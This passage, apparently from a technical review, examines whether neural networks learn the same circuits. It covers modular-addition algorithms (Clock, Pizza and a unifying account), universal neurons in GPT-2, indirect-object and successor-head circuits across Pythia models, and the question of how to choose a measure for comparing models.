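Next, they mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of trained attention increased, networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, perhaps because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may have used the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

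### A counterexample to universality?

These results looked like a counterexample to universality because the networks had learned the same task from the same data with perfect accuracy, and their designs differed only in how attention worked. Chughtai and colleagues had found different features within one general algorithm, but here the algorithm seemed to change. If such small networks could solve a simple sum in unrelated ways, researchers had little reason to expect a circuit from one language model to reappear in another.

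Networks may also learn algorithms other than the Clock and the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues applied their measures only to networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. In their experiments, 34% of one-layer transformers met this standard, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Because the cut-off was strict, some of the excluded networks may have used an imperfect version of the Clock or the Pizza, but the researchers left these cases to future work.

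### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argued in May 2025 that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem breaks a sum into smaller ones. To find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, one can work with remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. The total leaves remainder 1 when divided by either number, and 1 is the only hour with those remainders.

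A neuron can do part of this if its frequency divides n. On the 12-hour clock, a wave with k = 4 repeats every three hours, so the neuron can distinguish remainders after division by 3. If n is prime, no useful frequency divides it, and the neuron instead responds to numbers that are close together on its own circle, a group the researchers call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and only the correct answer fits them all.

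This account makes predictions that could have failed. One is that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only as the logarithm of n, and it did so in the Clock, Pizza and MLP networks they trained. The account also assumes that each first-layer neuron adds one wave in a to another in b:

input to neuron = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ, the phases, shift the waves along. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves, using more complicated ones in the later layers of transformers, accuracy stayed the same in most of the settings they tried. For n = 66, networks preferred frequencies that gave exact cosets.

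The same account covers the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found for shuffles, although McCracken and colleagues didn't test the many groups in between. The account doesn't show that Clock and Pizza are the same circuit. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to programs that use the same search method but store their data differently.

### Comparing the shapes of representations

In December 2025, several of the same researchers made a stronger claim. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks with constant attention and networks with trained attention learn the same kind of circuit, and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice.

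They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. Every pair of inputs gives one combination of activities, or one point in a space with as many dimensions as the group has neurons. The points for all the pairs form a shape. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, its input becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

Every neuron in the group therefore depends on the same two numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the points they define fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the group keeps each input's position separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a projection of the torus.

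The researchers used three tests to find which shape occurs. First, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which points vary most, to one group of neurons in each of two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, the Pizza model and the Clock model. In each model, two directions explained over 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. In an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, explaining the variation took four directions, and the points formed a torus.

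They trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases responds most when a = b. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most to pairs near the line a = b, while in the side-by-side MLP the pairs were spread out. The statistical distance between the two kinds of transformer, which would be zero if their distributions were identical, was about 0.03. The distance between either kind and the side-by-side MLP was at least 0.17.

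The third test used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. The numbers are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. In networks with one to three layers, both kinds of transformer mostly began with a disc and ended with a circle or a disc. The side-by-side MLP went from a torus to a circle. The method can miss small holes, and every output disc the researchers checked by hand was actually a ring with a small hole.

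### What remains in dispute

The paper's results make it hard to maintain that constant and trained attention produce completely unrelated algorithms, but they don't show that the algorithms are identical. The small difference between the two distributions is statistically significant, and the older measures still partly separate the networks. The distance between the two kinds of attention is 0.775 on gradient symmetricity and 0.21 on distance irrelevance. The paper describes them as close on these measures, but the gradient symmetricity difference is labelled very strong in its table.

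Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say these measures indicate how far a neuron's two phases differ. That difference varies widely among networks with trained attention, and their values overlap with those of networks with constant attention. On this reading, Clock and Pizza would be labels for the ends of a range. But some first-layer neurons in the trained-attention networks contain a wave in a + b, which is what the Clock computes. The researchers attribute this wave to attention acting as a weak multiplier. So part of the Clock seems to occur, even if it isn't the main part.

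Their theorem can't settle the matter because it assumes that every neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. This excludes the Clock, which needs a wave in a + b before the neurons. The argument therefore depends on how well the assumption fits trained networks.

Some of the apparent conflict with Nanda and colleagues arises because they described the neurons' activity after the ReLU, while the December paper describes it before. A ReLU can turn a sum of two waves into a signal that contains their product, much as squaring x + y produces the term 2xy. So products in the neurons' output don't by themselves show that attention had already multiplied the inputs.

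The side-by-side MLP also complicates the claim of a single solution. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues account for it by proposing that networks learn either a universal shape or a projection of it. But a projection can lose information. Pairs of opposite inputs all land on the centre of the disc but remain distinct on the torus, so the two designs should have trouble with different sums. Calling both shapes universal hides this difference in how the networks behave.

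Later papers have not settled on one view. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still cites Clock and Pizza as qualitatively different algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) presents them as two solutions to the same task, but also describes the abstract algorithm from May 2025 as unifying the known methods.

Researchers have also found other kinds of network that use waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a few dominant frequencies in networks that read their inputs one after another. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that image generators trained to add pictured numbers combine waves using trigonometric identities. But the networks differ in how much they rely on a few frequencies. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five frequencies held 98.5% of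 the strength of a transformer's embedding, but only about 75% in two MLPs. The study used one seed for each design.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose weights form nearly square waves, switching between two values rather than varying smoothly. The phases still add up as the algorithm requires. Some of these networks had trained on badly mislabelled data and got only 0.4% of sums right. When the researchers extracted the phases and built clean waves from them, accuracy rose to 95.8%. Two networks can therefore share most of an algorithm even when one almost always gives the wrong answer.

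### The level of description

Whether these networks have the same circuit depends on the level of comparison. Nearly all the networks that researchers have explained use waves to narrow down the answer, but the frequencies vary between networks, and some networks combine the two inputs differently. These findings are consistent with each other, but reporting only one could make universality look either secure or refuted.

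The choice of coordinates also matters. An earlier study of networks trained to multiply mod a prime found all frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* instead describes each number by its discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Mod 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Described this way, a network that multiplies can also use a clock. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) similarly suggests that, in general, networks trained from two different seeds share features if some rotation of one network's activity lines its features up with the other's.

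Such changes of coordinates can reveal real similarities, but the more of them researchers allow, the easier it becomes for two networks to match. It is therefore useful to check what researchers can predict about one network from what they know about another. From the shared algorithm, a researcher can predict that the network will use a few waves and that removing them will ruin its accuracy, but not which waves it will use. To predict which sums will fail when only one circle is left, the researcher also needs to know how the network combines its inputs, which the more abstract descriptions leave out.

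## The same language-model circuit across seeds, sizes and prompts

Language models trained on ordinary text are far too large to explain as completely as the networks that learn modular addition, so researchers compare selected parts, such as single neurons, heads with a known function, or the circuit for one narrow task.

### Neurons that match across seeds

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seeds, and did the same with five copies of GPT-2 medium. Changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make, so the result gives a rough upper limit on how many neurons less similar models will share.

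For each neuron in one copy, the researchers searched all layers of the other four for the neurons whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer in random proportions, which keeps most of the layer's information but destroys its individual neurons. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation:

excess = average over the other copies of (best correlation − best correlation after mixing)

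If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 before mixing and 0.2 after, its excess is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they said no threshold is principled. By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in a copy of GPT-2 medium were universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

Neurons with a close match in one copy usually had one in all the others, at a similar depth. Universal neurons also had an unusual firing pattern: they were silent most of the time and occasionally responded strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that represents a single feature.

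Many of these neurons fall into families. Neurons in the most common family each respond to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found "alphabet" neurons, which respond most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token (a comma, for example), to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as medicine.

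Neurons in later layers are often easier to describe by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons make a set of related tokens, such as years, more likely, and suppression neurons make such a set less likely. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons became the more common type near the end. This count covered every neuron, including those without a match, so models can have a similar distribution of neuron types across layers even where few of their individual neurons correspond.

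The researchers also found a neuron in the last layer that barely favours any token over another but has very large weights. When they fixed its activity at a high value, the final rescaling step shrank everything else in the residual stream. The ranking of possible next tokens hardly changed, but the model became less certain.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and grew in number, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Although these neurons are few, ablating them significantly increased the loss.

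It is unclear why GPT-2 small has a higher share of universal neurons than the other models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons may become rarer as models grow, but leave the question open. Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small but has less than a third of its share, so size can't be the whole explanation.

### Indirect object identification

Models could still share circuits even if few of their neurons match. One of the most studied circuits performs indirect object identification, which means choosing the right name to complete a sentence. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Researchers first traced this circuit in GPT-2 small, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for it in the Pythia models. It has three steps:

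1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Copy-suppression heads also affect the last step by making words that have already appeared less likely. In GPT-2 small, this makes the right answer less likely, but in Pythia it helps because the heads mainly suppress the repeated name.

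Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training on 300 billion tokens. They estimated how much each connection mattered by replacing its signal with the signal from a sentence with the opposite answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Then they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

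In Pythia-160M, the heads changed during training but the steps did not. Head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. To check whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers calculated a ratio for each step:

importance = (effect of ablating the heads for this step) / (effect of ablating every component that could influence it)

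The ratio for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads stayed above 70%, and the other ratios were generally above 50%. Larger models gave similar results, except that Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, while the others did. Larger models also tended to use more components for the task.

These ratios are good evidence that the known algorithm persists as models train and grow. But the researchers tested only for steps they already knew, so other mechanisms could account for the rest. They also varied size and training time but not the seed, and all the models came from one family with the same training data and batch size. These shared conditions may be why name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size. Aoyama and colleagues similarly found that size made little difference to when induction heads formed.

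### Successor heads

Successor heads, like induction heads, recur across model families. They turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

To identify such a head, they passed a token t through the embedding, the first MLP block and the head's OV circuit, then calculated the effect on the logits:

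effect(t) = W_U W_OV MLP(W_E t)

A head passes for "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. To count as a successor head, it has to pass for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, including numbers, days, months and letters. Numbers up to 200 make up most of the list, so a head could qualify on numbers alone. The test also measures only what a head does with a token, not whether it attends to the right one in real text.

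One head in Pythia-1.4B appears to handle different sequences in the same way. Using a sparse autoencoder, Gould and colleagues found ten features that correspond to a number's last digit. The feature for 2 is active for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "February" and "second". They then trained a simple classifier to read the last digit from the model's representations of numbers. The classifier also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

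Gould and colleagues consider their results evidence for a weak form of universality. Successor heads recur across models, but their position varies, even within one model. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that the main successor head, 5.9, lost this behaviour late in training while head 11.0 acquired it.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Comparing a circuit between models is harder if a model has more than one circuit for the task. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers have often done little to test how circuits behave when the prompt changes. It examines the GPT-2 small circuit on variants of the original prompt, including some that repeat both names.

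Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method splits a head's QK circuit into pairs of directions:

s(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (x(i) · uₖ)(vₖ · x(j))

The head attends from position i to position j if the stream at i has a large projection onto some uₖ and the stream at j has a large projection onto the matching vₖ. For each pair of positions, the researchers looked for the earlier components that wrote along these directions. They removed these contributions one at a time, starting with the most important, until the head no longer attended from i to j.

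The prompts came in two name orders and 15 wordings. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is Justin, the first person named. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it is Kelly, the second. The researchers grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for each name order, while Pythia-160M's fell into smaller groups that followed the wording.

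In GPT-2 small, the name-mover head 9.9 works with both name orders but receives different signals for each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark that name as something like "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same feature at the final position, and head 9.9 matches the two. This matching can't work when the answer is the first name, so the circuit then relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

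A language model wrote these descriptions, and in an automated test only 63% of the signals sampled from GPT-2 small had a description that fitted them better than chance. But the researchers also measured the difference between the signals directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the descriptions.

A similar pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model, when it was given the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits shared many components but grouped first by name order and then by language. They also differed more between more distantly related languages, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

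### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads six tokens, then ten distracting tokens, then the first five again, and must output the sixth. The tokens in each prompt all came from one of four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training data, so the task stayed the same when the band changed.

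The researchers used ACDC, a program that starts with the whole network and tests connections one at a time. It removes a connection if replacing its signal with the one from a scrambled prompt barely changes the output. They ran it on five Pythia models, with three fresh sets of prompts for each of the four bands and for a mixture of them, which gave 75 circuits.

The table shows the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The last column shows how well connections found for only one band, or for the mixture, work on other inputs.

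| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit on other inputs, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

An overlap of 0.37 between circuits from different bands is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because two searches within the same band gave circuits that overlapped hardly any more. Connections unique to one band also helped with the others. In Pythia-1.4B, adding them to the connections that all the circuits shared raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point.

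The likely reason is redundancy. When several routes are equivalent, ACDC can remove some of them without much effect, and small differences between prompts determine which ones are left.

A control experiment tested whether the method could detect a real difference between circuits. It used small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In these six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

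The way researchers evaluate a circuit can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete, which hides variation between circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search removed. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions was 85 percentage points higher with this method than when only those connections were kept.

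*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* criticises Tigges and colleagues for comparing circuits at the level of heads without testing whether the structural changes they reported affected function. Some of those changes may be noise from the search, but the change in head 4.6 is harder to dismiss because a separate test of the head's behaviour also showed it.

The results don't contradict those of Franco and colleagues. Reversing the names changes which cue identifies the answer, but using rarer words doesn't change the copying rule. ACDC also records only which components connect, not what signals pass between them, so it could have missed the difference at head 9.9. Franco and colleagues, however, did not test whether a circuit found with one name order also works with the other. Their groups show that the model uses different signals, but not that it needs both sets.

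### The same features in rotated coordinates

Two models can also represent the same features along different directions in the residual stream. Suppose the stream contains only two numbers. In model A, the first measures how French a text is and the second how formal it is. In model B, both feature directions are rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise. A text with 3 units of French and 1 of formality gives (3, 1) in A and (−1, 3) in B.

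A tool built for A would read B's numbers as −1 for French and 3 for formality. Rotating them back 90 degrees, from (x, y) to (y, −x), gives (3, 1), which the tool reads correctly.

A rotation need not affect what a model computes. If a layer multiplies the stream x by weights W, one can rotate the stream by R and adjust the weights to compensate:

(W Rᵀ)(R x) = W x

Neurons in an MLP don't have this freedom, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Matching individual neurons therefore makes more sense than matching individual coordinates of the residual stream.

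*Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes that models trained from different seeds learn the same features up to such a rotation. Its author, Jordan McCann, trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia-70M and scored how well it reconstructed the activity of eight copies with other seeds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The average scores at different points in the network ranged from −2.11 to 0.75.

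McCann then found the rotation R that best aligned the activity of the two models, A₁ and A₂, on one batch of text, by minimising

‖A₂R − A₁‖

After this correction, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the models seem to share no preferred set of coordinates.

Interpretability tools that work on activity should therefore transfer between models after a single rotation, which takes little compute to find. These tools include sparse autoencoders, classifiers that read a property from the stream, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Tools that work on weights or individual components should transfer less well.

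The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Sparse autoencoders transferred well by the reconstruction score, but a high score is easy to get. In a smaller transformer that tracks nested brackets, McCann tested random noise with the same average and correlations between coordinates as real activity. The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98, while rotated activity from another seed scored 0.976 to 0.990. A high score may therefore mean only that the activity has a similar overall spread in both models.

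A more informative test is whether the features are active on the same tokens. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two models was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The models therefore share some features, but one would expect much higher correlations if they differed only by a rotation.

McCann reports that three steering vectors from one copy of Pythia-70M, applied without rotation, changed the output of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original's. The rotation hypothesis predicts this failure, but so does the hypothesis that the models have little in common. Checking whether the vectors work after rotation would be a better test.

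McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each copy and compared the directions of their features without any rotation. In the middle layers, at least 99% of the features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. McCann rightly warns that this common measure is misleading, because the autoencoders did not transfer. The matches are still hard to explain, since the directions should not have matched if a random rotation separated the models. The autoencoders may have started from the same random values and kept some of that resemblance.

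The hypothesis doesn't extend to circuits. McCann aligned the weights of two bracket-tracking transformers as closely as possible, then used one to predict how much ablating each component would harm the other. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. All of this evidence comes from small models, the largest with about 70 million parameters. McCann leaves models above 10 billion to future work.

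### Separate answers for code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, without needing to match their neurons or directions. It covers 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust, each a programming construct such as a loop or an import.

For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use the construct and another set in which its keyword appears only in comments, text strings or variable names. The concept's circuit, in Wilam's sense, consists of the neurons that are active on all the prompts that use it. If A is this set and B is the equivalent set for the keyword alone, then

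concept fraction = (number of neurons in A but not in B) / (number in A)

The fraction is high if many neurons respond to the construct and not just to the word. Wilam calculated it for each model and used the results to answer three questions.

The same concepts tended to have their own circuitry in both models. The models' rankings of concepts by this fraction correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.

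The circuitry was strongest at very different depths in Qwen and DeepSeek. The fraction peaked at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek.

The circuits also grew differently from layer to layer. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits spiked early, at layers 2 and 3. DeepSeek's were nearly empty until layers 10 to 12 and then grew smoothly.

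Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for how they organise it. The first finding is weaker than it may sound, because the models agree on a ranking of concepts, not on the circuits themselves. Wilam notes that the fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is. Since a word such as "for" is equally ambiguous for both models, they could rank the concepts similarly even if they compute them differently.

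The disagreement about which layers are involved also depends on the method. Wilam counted a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeded 0.5, and used this threshold in every layer of both models. If activations are generally larger in one model, or grow faster with depth, the threshold will select different layers. Simple classifiers could tell constructs from mere keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy in every layer of Qwen, so the information isn't confined to the late layers.

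Wilam also ablated concept-specific neurons in Qwen's Python circuits. The ablations clearly had the expected effect for four concepts and marginally for two, but not for "break". Wilam did not run this test in DeepSeek or for Rust, and two models are too few to tell which differences are typical.

### Choosing a measure

Correlating individual neurons can miss real similarity between models. Suppose one model has two neurons with independent activities x and y of equal spread, and another has two neurons with activities (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The second pair contains the same information, rotated by 45 degrees, but no neuron correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the other model. If hundreds of neurons were mixed this way, the best correlations would be close to zero. This is another reason not to treat the 1–5% of matching neurons in GPT-2 as a count of shared features.

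A flexible measure can find similarity where there is none. A linear map from 512 neurons to one has 512 adjustable weights, so on 500 inputs it can usually reproduce any values, including random ones. A rotation is more restricted because it must preserve distances and angles, but in 512 dimensions it still has 130,816 adjustable parameters. Researchers should therefore test an alignment on text they did not use to find it.

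They also need to know what the measure gives for models that are the same and for models that are different. Two searches on the same model show how much variation comes from the method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that variation explained most of the apparent difference between bands. For models that are different, random noise with realistic correlations is a better control than unstructured noise, and models known to use different mechanisms are better still.

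The measure should also suit the purpose. Reusing a sparse autoencoder requires features that are active on the same inputs after alignment, even if the weights differ. Predicting the effect of ablating a head also requires the components to correspond. The Pythia-70M copies would be good for comparing such measures because they are public and differ in their seeds. Researchers could match their neurons, align their features and trace the same circuit in each copy, then check whether pairs that are similar by one measure are also similar by the others.
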